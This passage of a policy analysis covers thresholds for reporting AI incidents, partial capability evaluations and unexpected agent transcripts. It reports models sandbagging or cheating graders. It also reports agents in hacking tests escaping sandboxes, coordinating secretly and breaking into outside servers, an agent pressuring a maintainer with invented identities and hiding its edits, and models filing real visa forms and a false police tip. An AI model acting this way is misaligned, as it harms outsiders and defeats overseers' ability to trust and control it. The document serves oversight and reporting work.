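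Requiring a second positive makes sense at this cost per false alarm. Reporting every alert that fails the first check would cost $570 million, more than never reporting, while reporting only those that fail both checks would cost about $193 million. When a false alarm costs $0.2 million, the same requirement raises the total from $100 million to about $146 million, because the extra missed thefts cost more than the avoided false alarms save.

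### Rival rules on the same example

Few reporting rules state a probability or a cost. The table applies the main alternatives to the same 1,000 alerts. It excludes the cost of the checks and assumes the developer runs a second check only on alerts that fail the first.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Total cost if a false alarm costs $0.2 million | Total cost if it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
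| Expected cost | One positive at the lower price, two at the higher | $100 million | $193 million |
| Fixed list that names a positive check | Every positive | $100 million | $570 million |
| "Reasonable belief", read as more likely than not | Two positives | $146 million | $193 million |
| "Report unless it can be ruled out", read literally | Everything | $196 million | $4.9 billion |
| False-alarm rate capped at 5% | Positives from a stricter check that catches 60% of thefts | $170 million | $405 million |
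| Worst case | Everything | $196 million | $4.9 billion |

Legislators tend to favour a fixed list of events, as in California and New York, because it is easy to apply and enforce. A list can also include findings. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led programme to build very powerful AI, would require a report whenever a model shows one of a pre-specified list of capabilities. A list that names only "theft of weights" gives little guidance on an alert that has a 14% chance of being a theft. Naming a positive forensic check makes the list clear, and at the lower price such a list matches the expected-cost rule. But the list doesn't change when the price rises, and it then does worse than having no reports at all.

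Lists also omit whatever their drafters failed to foresee. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that a dormant wiki filled with posts by AI agents doesn't fit cleanly into any category in the EU's code. OpenAI addressed that gap voluntarily in September 2026 by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. A developer can also exploit a list by describing an event in words that aren't on it, or by dropping a test whose result would be reportable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends that policymakers derive thresholds from their goals and keep the power to change both what a threshold measures and its value. This helps, but a revised list will still lag behind new kinds of behaviour.

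"Reasonable belief" adapts better to unforeseen events, and lawyers are used to applying such standards, but people attach very different probabilities to the phrase. One positive check falls well short if it means more likely than not, but is more than enough for a cautious compliance officer who takes it to mean one chance in ten. Doctors who must decide whether to report suspected child abuse have the same difficulty. In *Reasonable suspicion in reporting child maltreatment*, Berthold, Jud and colleagues (2021) note that vague legal wording leads people to interpret the threshold very differently. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared paediatricians in the United States and Germany and found that inconsistencies in individual doctors' judgments influenced their reporting more than legislation did.

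Every verbal standard implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody intended one. A threshold of 50% treats the two as equally bad. A threshold of 20% treats a miss as four times as bad, and one of 1% treats it as 99 times as bad. Few people who write rules about catastrophic risk would accept a 50% threshold if it were stated as a number.

OpenAI's policy on referring its users to the police shows how a verbal threshold can fail. In June 2025 the company banned a ChatGPT account that its automated system had flagged and a person had reviewed, but it did not refer the account to the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" their threshold required. Eight months after the ban, DW reports, the account's owner killed eight people in British Columbia.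 By then OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account if it found it today.

One terrible case that went unreported doesn't prove that the old threshold was too high, because that depends on how many similar accounts belong to people who never hurt anyone and how much a police referral harms them. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its number of referrals. Without one, outsiders can't tell how far the threshold has fallen or whether it is now about right.

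A company can evade a belief standard by making sure nobody senior forms the belief. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission guards against this in its reporting rules (CPSC, 2019). A manufacturer must report when it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a dangerous defect. The regulator treats the company as knowing whatever it would have known if it had taken due care. It also normally allows no more than five days for information to get from an employee who can see its significance to the person responsible for reporting.

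The same regulator uses "report unless it can be ruled out" for the most serious cases. If information suggests that a defect may have caused a death or grievous injury, the company must report it unless it has investigated and determined that the information isn't reportable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly recommends very conservative reporting thresholds while the science of evaluating models is immature. This standard is attractive because a developer that can't rule out a danger has to report it, which gives the developer a reason to run good tests.

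Read literally, however, this rule always requires a report, because a negative check still leaves a 0.45% chance of theft. In practice, it too needs a numerical threshold. If "ruled out" means below 0.5%, one negative check is enough, but even two leave a probability of about 0.1%. The easiest way to cheat is to choose the threshold after seeing the result. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, evaluators should set their "rule in" and "rule out" scores before running a test and must disclose whether they did. A resentful developer could also comply by reporting everything and leaving the authority to find the real dangers.

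The fourth alternative sets a limit on the false-alarm rate and then catches as many dangers as it can within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this approach, and the conventional limit is 5%, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes. It suits an agency with few staff, or anyone who refuses to assign a cost to a catastrophe. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) compares it with the expected-cost threshold, which requires knowing the costs and gives no explicit control over the false-alarm rate.

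In the example, the forensic check flags 10% of harmless alerts, so a 5% cap on that rate forces the developer to make the check stricter. If the stricter check catches 60% of thefts, the developer misses eight instead of four. The cap doesn't depend on the base rate or on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If only one alert in 10,000 were real, the same cap would allow more than 800 false alarms for each theft caught.

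In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) applied a standard method to data on whether defendants reoffend, with a 25% cap on one kind of error. The method typically kept that error below the cap but left the other, uncapped kind well above 25%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that even a capped false-alarm rate that is below its cap in the available data may be far above it in reality.

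A developer that wants to report less could calibrate its check on harmless cases that look unusually suspicious. This would raise the measured false-alarm rate, and the cap on that rate would then require the developer to flag fewer alerts. To prevent this, a legislator could cap the miss rate instead. Kaur calculates that if a dangerous model would fail one prompt in 100, requiring it to pass 299 prompts in a row keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%.

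Sometimes nobody can defend any probability, such as when an AI agent behaves in a way that nobody has seen before. Worst-case rules, which the statistician Abraham Wald helped develop, compare only the worst result of each choice. The worst result of reporting is a wasted $0.2 million or $5 million, and the worst result of silence is a loss of $20 million, so the developer reports. People who worry most about irreversible harm find this approach natural. But the rule doesn't take evidence into account, so a negative check doesn't change the decision. Whoever can describe the most frightening outcome also gains an advantage. A developer could reply that a report might leak and help the next thief, and the rule provides no way to decide which story deserves more weight.

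A range of probabilities is usually better than a single estimate. Suppose experts agree only that between 0.5% and 5% of alerts are real. After a positive check, the probability that an alert is real is between about 4% and 30%. If the reporting threshold is 1%, the developer should report whichever expert is right. If it is 20%, the answer depends on which expert is right, and a worst-case rule is a reasonable way to decide. The developer can also calculate how rare real alerts would have to be for a positive check to fall below the threshold. For the 1% threshold, the answer is fewer than one in 800, and people may be able to agree on whether real alerts are that rare even if they can't agree on a base rate.

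The expected-cost rule is also open to abuse, because a developer that estimates its own p, C_F and C_M can justify withholding almost any finding. The calculation therefore works best when the people who write the reporting requirement do it. They can do the arithmetic once, publish the costs they assumed, and state in words which findings exceed the threshold. A broader duty to report on reasonable suspicion can then cover findings they did not foresee.

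### Investigating before reporting

A developer can look for more evidence before deciding whether to report or drop the matter. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that Pauker and Kassirer added this option to their model in 1980. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats if it is above an upper one, and orders a test if it is in between.

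A check is worth running only if its result could change the decision. The table compares the expected loss per alert for three choices, excluding the effort of the check and any delay.

| Situation | Report now | Stay silent | Check, then report only a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked alert, false alarm costs $0.2 million | $0.20 million | $0.40 million | $0.10 million |
| One positive, false alarm costs $0.2 million | $0.17 million | $2.81 million | $0.58 million |
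| One positive, false alarm costs $5 million | $4.30 million | $2.81 million | $0.99 million |

In the second row, the developer should report after a positive first check without waiting for a second, even if the second would be free and instant. A positive followed by a negative leaves a probability of about 3.5%, still above the 1% threshold, so the second result couldn't change the decision. A second check is useful in this row only when the first is negative. A negative followed by a positive also gives a probability of about 3.5%, so the developer would report an alert it otherwise wouldn't have, and the second check is worth up to about $52,000 per alert. In the third row, a second check on an alert whose first check was positive saves about $1.8 million.

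Delay reduces these savings, because a thief can use the time. Suppose that each day of waiting reduces the harm a report can avert, initially $20 million, by $2 million. The probability of theft is 14%, and the second check would catch 80% of thefts, so each day's delay has an expected cost of about $0.22 million. After roughly eight days, this cost cancels the $1.8 million saving. For the unchecked alert in the first row, the same calculation allows about three days. If the check's result would take longer, the developer should report the alert unchecked.

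Mathematical work on decisions under time pressure supports this pattern. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that, in the problems it studies, a larger penalty for delay leads to an earlier alarm, and a larger penalty for each observation leads to an earlier decision. Frazier and Yu's *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* studies someone who must choose between two explanations before a deadline that may be uncertain. The range of probabilities at which further investigation is worthwhile narrows over time and eventually disappears. A finding that justified more investigation on Monday may therefore justify a report on Thursday, even without new evidence.

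Their result requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for making the wrong choice. If it is smaller, a decision-maker may prefer to let the time run out, and that preference can grow stronger as the deadline approaches. A reporting rule with a trivial penalty for missing the deadline could have this effect.

Without a deadline, "still investigating" is the safest answer for a developer, because an open case counts as neither a false alarm nor a miss. Rava and Gang describe a similar problem in statistics, where a method that may decline to classify difficult cases can achieve a low error rate by rarely deciding. They measure errors only among the cases the method decided, and try to leave as few cases undecided as possible. A regulator could take a similar approach by asking developers how many investigations they have open, and for how long.

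The consumer product rules offer a workable deadline. A company that has reportable information must report it within 24 hours. If the company is unsure whether information is reportable, CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* allows it up to ten working days to investigate, or longer if it can show that it reasonably needs more time. After that, the regulator presumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have revealed. A company therefore gains nothing by investigating slowly or avoiding people who might have answers. Ten working days would be too long for a suspected theft of weights in which the loss that can still be averted shrinks daily, but the presumption would work with a shorter limit.

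The regulator also reduces the downsides of reporting early. A company can report while its investigation continues, and can deny in the report itself that its product is defective. Many reports lead to no corrective action. Each of these lowers C_F, and therefore the probability at which a company ought to report. If an AI developer could send a short preliminary report and withdraw it later without penalty, it would have less reason to finish investigating before reporting.

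Some investigations cannot produce more evidence. For example, the machine that had connected to the weights server was wiped, so unless another record survives, waiting will not change the probability, and the developer has to decide whether to report based on what it already knows.

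## Assessing a partly successful capability evaluation

A developer whose model partly passes a capability test can usually test it again. Before deciding what the result means, an assessor should check what the test measures, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability, how many attempts they made, whether the model recognised the test or held back, whether the graders made mistakes, and what outside experts think of the output. Following that order helps, because the number of attempts doesn't matter if the test measured the wrong thing.

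### What the test measures and how hard the testers tried

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the common kinds of test. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer considers safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe stops most would-be attackers. In a threat simulation, people carry out a safe imitation of a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. A model's failure on a bottleneck assessment is reassuring only if the experts picked the right bottleneck. Threat simulations don't depend on that choice, but they take so much of people's time that the samples are usually small.

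*STREAM (ChemBio)* uses a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting to show how far a score can rule a skill in or out. A model that scores below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, almost certainly lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work.

A model can score very high on an evaluation and still be far from enabling real harm. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing the tests and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 0.57 on illustrated virology questions, while human experts averaged 0.22. Yet none of the twelve biologists who used the model in a trial managed to write a complete procedure for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic adds that even a perfect written procedure would be difficult to carry out.

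A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The same card reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made a piece of software 190 times faster with standard supporting tools and 427 times faster with experimental ones. Testers who used only the standard tools would have measured less than half the speedup the model could achieve.

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, raises a similar worry about a test of biological design. Human participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers value their time at $150 to $250 an hour. The model had about $50 of computing. The reviewers ask Anthropic to give the model a larger computing budget, or to show how its score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers haven't found the model's limit.

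### Counting attempts

In the first hypothetical case, the model failed the fifth stage of the pathogen test once. This is weak evidence that it can't complete that stage, since a model that usually succeeds will sometimes fail.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave reasonably possible, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound:

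**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If all 20 attempts fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. When some attempts succeed, the usual method gives a two-sided 95% range, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

| Result | True success rates it allows |
|---|---|
| 0 in 1 | Up to 95% |
| 0 in 5 | Up to 45% |
| 0 in 12 | Up to 22% |
| 0 in 20 | Up to 14% |
| 0 in 299 | Up to 1% |
| 3 in 20 | 3% to 38% |
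| 30 in 200 | 10% to 21% |

A developer that would worry about a 10% success rate can't dismiss that possibility after 20 failures and would need 29. An attacker can also try repeatedly. At a 14% success rate, ten attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success, although a novice may not be able to tell which answer is the good one.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the testers ran four prompts five times each, and the model gave nearly the same answer each time it received a given prompt, they have closer to four independent attempts than 20, and the upper bound rises to about 53%.

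Partial scores give more information than a pass or fail. In the virus trial, graders looked for 18 mistakes that would each ruin the procedure. The twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average, and the best made two. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as notable. But even these scores vary a lot between small groups. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model probably wasn't worse at virology, since each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days instead of three.

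### Held-back answers and grading errors

A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. This possibility makes a failure less reassuring without making a success less worrying.

Some evidence suggests that models often suspect they are being tested. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party page that quotes the system card, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Those weren't biology tests, and a model that suspects a test may not underperform on it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's mentions of being tested were significantly more frequent than those of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

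Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that many of its biology tests used a version of the model with the usual safeguards removed, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Even this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the dangerous tasks, though Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small. Testers can look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by comparing results across versions of a model and kinds of test. For example, a model that is excellent at general biology but unexpectedly weak on pathogens should be tested further.

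Models can also raise their scores by cheating. In a forecasting test, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded that run, but a reader who saw only the score would have overestimated the model's ability.

Graders make mistakes in both directions too. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 that Mythos Preview scored. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to shorter answers, which omitted small steps that earn marks, and doesn't believe the model is less capable. A rule that required a report at 0.80 would not have applied to Mythos 5, partly because of its writing style. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report whether graders knew if a person or a model had written each answer, how often graders disagreed, and whether anyone had compared an automated grader with human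 experts.

Outside experts can judge things that a marking scheme misses. More than a dozen specialists rated Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. As with any other test, a small sample makes an expert panel less reliable. The review of Mythos 5.1 agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but notes that the company may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and didn't disclose any outside assessment of these risks.

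### When a person can supply the missing stage

Suppose a task has four independent stages and the model is good at all of them except the third. The success rates below are invented.

| Who attempts the task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with a user who adds nothing | 90% | 80% | 5% | 90% | 3% |
| The model, with a person who can do stage 3 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
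| The same person without the model | 20% | 20% | 90% | 20% | 0.7% |

The model fails the complete task 97 times in 100, but it makes someone with the skill to complete the failed stage about 80 times more likely to succeed. The danger depends on how many people have that skill and might want to misuse it. If the stage takes years of practice in a specialised laboratory, there may be very few of them. If any competent technician could do it, or an attacker could buy it as a service, the model's failure at that stage offers little protection.

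The person must also notice the model's errors. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 complained that the models stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Someone who can do stage 3 but can't detect an error in stage 2 will do much worse than 58%.

The developer in the first invented case can learn a good deal from one more test, in which it gives the model a correct answer to the fifth stage and enough time to finish the sixth. If the model then succeeds, the developer can report that it completes every stage except the fifth, rather than only that it completes four of the six. An authority would then know to worry about people who can complete the fifth stage without the model's help.

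### How mistakes show in the write-up

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting a test, and a reader can give a report a full point, half a point or nothing on each. It covers question-based tests rather than trials with human participants. The score is for the write-up, not the test, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly. The criteria are useful because many mistakes leave a visible gap in the write-up.

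| Mistake | How it shows in the write-up |
|---|---|
| Treating no successes as no ability | "The model cannot", with no number of attempts or range |
| Hiding a dangerous best result | An average without a maximum |
| Counting refusals as inability | No statement of which version the testers used or which safeguards were on |
| Trying too little | "We used custom prompting", with no tools, budget or examples |
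| Choosing the pass mark afterwards | No statement of whether the developer set the mark before the test |
| Treating one failed stage as total failure | One score for the whole task |
| Treating a high test score as proof of danger | "Better than experts", without saying which experts or how the test differs from real work |
| Comparing unlike trials | A rise or fall between models, without the time or tools each group had |

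Some of these details could help an attacker. The standard lets a developer leave them out of the public version if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms this in the write-up.

### Early-warning levels

A test shows what a model could do on one day with one set of tools. Users will find better prompts later, and the developer may not repeat the test for months. A company that waits for a test to show a dangerous capability will therefore act too late, so some companies set a lower threshold for action.

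Suppose a score of 80% would mean real danger, and that in the past better prompting has added ten points to such scores and models have gained another five before the next test. The early-warning level should then be 65%, which leaves a safety margin of 15 points. A model that reaches 65% probably isn't dangerous yet, but the developer can no longer be confident that it will stay below 80% until the next test.

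Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that several companies use graded levels, such as medium, high and critical, and start adding protections well before risk becomes intolerable. It also lists as an open question how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model has crossed a level. Most companies haven't stated how far their warning levels are from the danger they are meant to anticipate, so it is hard to know whether the margin is adequate.

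Safety margins can get in the way of legitimate research. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that sent many biology questions to a weaker model. The company said it had prioritized catching dangerous requests so that it could launch sooner, and would make the filters more precise later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the number of biology requests the filters blocked by about 85%. Such filters inconvenience researchers every day, so imposing them, like cancelling a release, requires stronger evidence than filing a safety report.

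### Decisions made without proof

Developers have several times added protections because they couldn't rule a capability out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required it to show that a new model could not significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic said it hadn't established that Opus 4 could provide such help, but could no longer rule it out. It applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, including filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights. British and American government institutes tested the model before release under voluntary agreements.

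Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability under its own framework, which defined that level as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it switched on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Both governments' institutes tested those safeguards too. No law at the time required either company to report its decision, and a voluntary testing agreement doesn't oblige a company to disclose every worrying result.

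In 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against two thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic training. The evidence on CB-1 included the virus trial, the experts' median rating of 2, which Anthropic treats as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and good results on most of the automated tests. Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether any model passes this threshold, so it applied filters as though this one did. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 because no participant produced a plan without critical flaws. It also considered findings from outside testers, including government organisations.

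Mythos 5 was a closer call. Anthropic organised six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, and asked them to protect rice from an invented disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck, so the result doesn't show that the generalists were better. But it would be surprising if specialists still had a large advantage, and CB-2 is meant to detect a model that removes that advantage.

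Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was "near the border" but hadn't crossed it, mainly because the model had few original ideas and carried out plans whose flaws it had already noticed. Anthropic still added the new biology filters to the public version and limited the unrestricted version to vetted users. No incident rule required a report, but officials could read the finding in the published card, and Anthropic had to give the AI Office a model report under the EU's code.

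Anthropic has made the same judgement about two later models. Its September card for Mythos 5.1 says the company holds its CB-2 conclusion "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards. For Mythos 5.2, in November, 13 of 16 people working on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again offers the version with safeguards to everyone and the other to organisations that pass a check (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed it.

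Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 ability unless there is compelling evidence against it, but it doesn't treat a model as having CB-2 ability merely because the evidence is uncertain. This may be sensible, since CB-2 is much harder to meet and the company adds some protections anyway. A reporting rule worded only as "could not rule out" would still let a developer choose either approach.

### Whether a capability should be reportable without an incident

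*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a US government coordinator receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass the important ones to agencies that can act on them. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they publish it. In one of the paper's examples, a developer finds that its unreleased model is good at cyberattacks and works with the government to protect critical infrastructure with it before release. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

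The best argument for a duty to report is that defences take time to build. Hospitals can't prepare for a new pathogen, or utilities repair their software, in the days after an attack. People are already trying to misuse these models. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped activity that could have supported biological weapons. If the law requires a report only after an incident, officials may not learn of a capability until someone has used it.

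The best argument against mandatory reporting here is that a capability, unlike a theft, develops gradually, and its boundaries are a matter of judgement. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vagueness could lead some companies to report too much for fear of liability and others to report too little for fear that the law won't protect them. Anthropic now applies ASL-3 filters to all its recent frontier models, so if it had to report every model that might help with known weapons, officials would get a similar report at each release and learn very little.

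That objection defeats a duty to report every worrying score, but not a narrower duty. A developer could be required to report the first time it can no longer rule out a named capability, or the first time it adds protections because of one. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Mythos 5 would all have required a report, while a routine successor with the same result would not. Each of these decisions has a date and a written justification, so a short report would take little work, and under the cost formula it would be worth making even if the danger is unlikely.

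The authority would need to define the capabilities itself. In April 2026 Anthropic described CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" capable groups, and acknowledged that on a very literal reading many models already had it. By June the threshold required a model to be able to stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the wording, and the new version is clearer. But it is also harder to meet, so a reporting duty tied to the company's own definition would have narrowed just as its models approached the threshold.

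## Assessing an unexpected agent transcript

One transcript rarely shows why an agent did something odd. The agent that opened the password file may have a tendency to act this way in many similar situations, or it may have done so by accident, because of something specific to that run. An accident may still need reporting because it can do damage. A tendency is usually worse, since every copy of the model shares it and the next run may have access to something more valuable.

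Six questions help an assessor tell them apart. Did the operator or an attacker instruct the action? Did it cross a stated limit? Did it reach anyone outside? Does it recur when someone replays the scenario? Does the model's stated reasoning match what it did? How often do monitors flag harmless transcripts? An assessor can answer the early questions with little more than the transcript and the agent's instructions, and a clear answer can save days of work on the rest. In the worked example below, which uses invented figures, the engineer starts from a base rate of 10%, meaning that one in ten comparable episodes has turned out to show a tendency.

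The questions can be applied to several incidents from 2026 that left enough public evidence. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic assessed four incidents from its own hacking tests. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, covers one of the institute's tests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) traces the police tip, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the timing of the visa applications.

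| Episode | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July, and EU authorities |
| Claude Mythos 5 targets a software maintainer in AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub and other affected parties; the public on 4 August |
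| Claude models attack real organisations in four hacking-test incidents | The earliest known in January | Three by 30 July, the fourth in August | The affected parties; the public on 30 July and 9 September |
| A Claude model files 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | The State Department and the White House; the public in October |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | The police on 7 or 8 October, the public on 9 October |

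### Who instructed the action

If the operator told the agent to open the file, the episode shows only that the model follows instructions. If the agent opened it because an attacker had planted text in the software, the engineer has found a different problem, that the model follows instructions from outsiders. It is then very unlikely that the model collects passwords on its own initiative, but someone has to find the attacker.

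An unexpected transcript is difficult to assess when the instructions partly cover what the agent did. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which asks models to break into computers. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents in separate runs were using a shared software service as an improvised message board. The instructions covered attacks on the practice targets, but nobody had told the agents to scan OpenAI's own network or to work together. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test, which is understandable because the test was expected to produce hacking.

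That alert was one of several early signals. On 26 May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, told the vendor about the flaw the next day and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The company says its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the message board. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and by 13 July they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

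Each signal had an acceptable explanation on its own, but together they showed the same kind of conduct in separate runs over six weeks, which is hard to explain as an accident. An assessor should therefore look for similar transcripts before accepting an innocent explanation for the first one.

The tasks partly caused the behavior. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A tendency that appears only when a task can't be done properly is still worth knowing about, because agents meet broken tasks in ordinary work too. OpenAI also found that the models' propensity to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it gives customers. A report about a tendency should therefore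 specify the setup in which it appeared.

### Whether it crossed a stated limit

When an agent crosses a clear limit, an accident is a less likely explanation, because the clear limit rules out a misunderstanding about what the agent was allowed to do. The visa applications are a fairly clear example. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. It did this in both May and August, which suggests a tendency to work around obstacles. However, the 19 applications in August are weaker evidence than they look, because they are closer to one event than to 19 if the same broken practice page caused them all.

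Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a police tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty. The tip broke no stated rule. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but adds that its view may change. If that is right, the episode is weak evidence of a tendency to deceive. It does show a gap in the instructions, which would probably lead to another false form until someone fixed it.

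An unwritten limit can matter as much as a written one. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary before. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and no reasonable reading of it permits this. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent that has merely misunderstood its task has no reason to disguise what it did, so concealment should sharply raise the probability that the behavior reflects a tendency.

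AISI also admits to errors that made the task harder. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt is not good evidence that the behaviour was an accident.

### Whether it reached anyone outside

Whether an agent's actions reached outsiders matters a great deal for urgency, but it reveals little about whether the model has a tendency to act this way, because it depends mainly on how well the test environment was sealed. In Anthropic's four incidents, a configuration error had left the internet connected. Identical behaviour in a properly sealed test would have affected nobody outside it, yet would have been almost as strong evidence about the model. Contact with real systems does add some evidence, because the agent had a chance to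 notice signs that they were real.

For the same reason, a failed attack is little reassurance. A human maintainer refused the malicious code in AISI's test, and a member of the public who suspected a file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI observes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which is not evidence that the agent is safe.

Outsiders may also hold the missing evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not realise that they were probably investigating the same incident until they compared stolen credentials on 20 July. A developer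 with an unexplained log of outbound traffic could save days by asking whoever received it.

### Replaying the scenario

The engineer can restore the software to the moment before the agent opened the password file and let the model continue from there 20 times. Suppose a model with a tendency to open such files would open it in 30% of replays, and a model that opened it by accident would do so in 1%.

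| Replays in which the agent opens the file | Probability of a standing tendency |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.01% |
| 1 of 20 | 0.5% |
| 2 of 20 | 16% |
| 3 of 20 | 89% |

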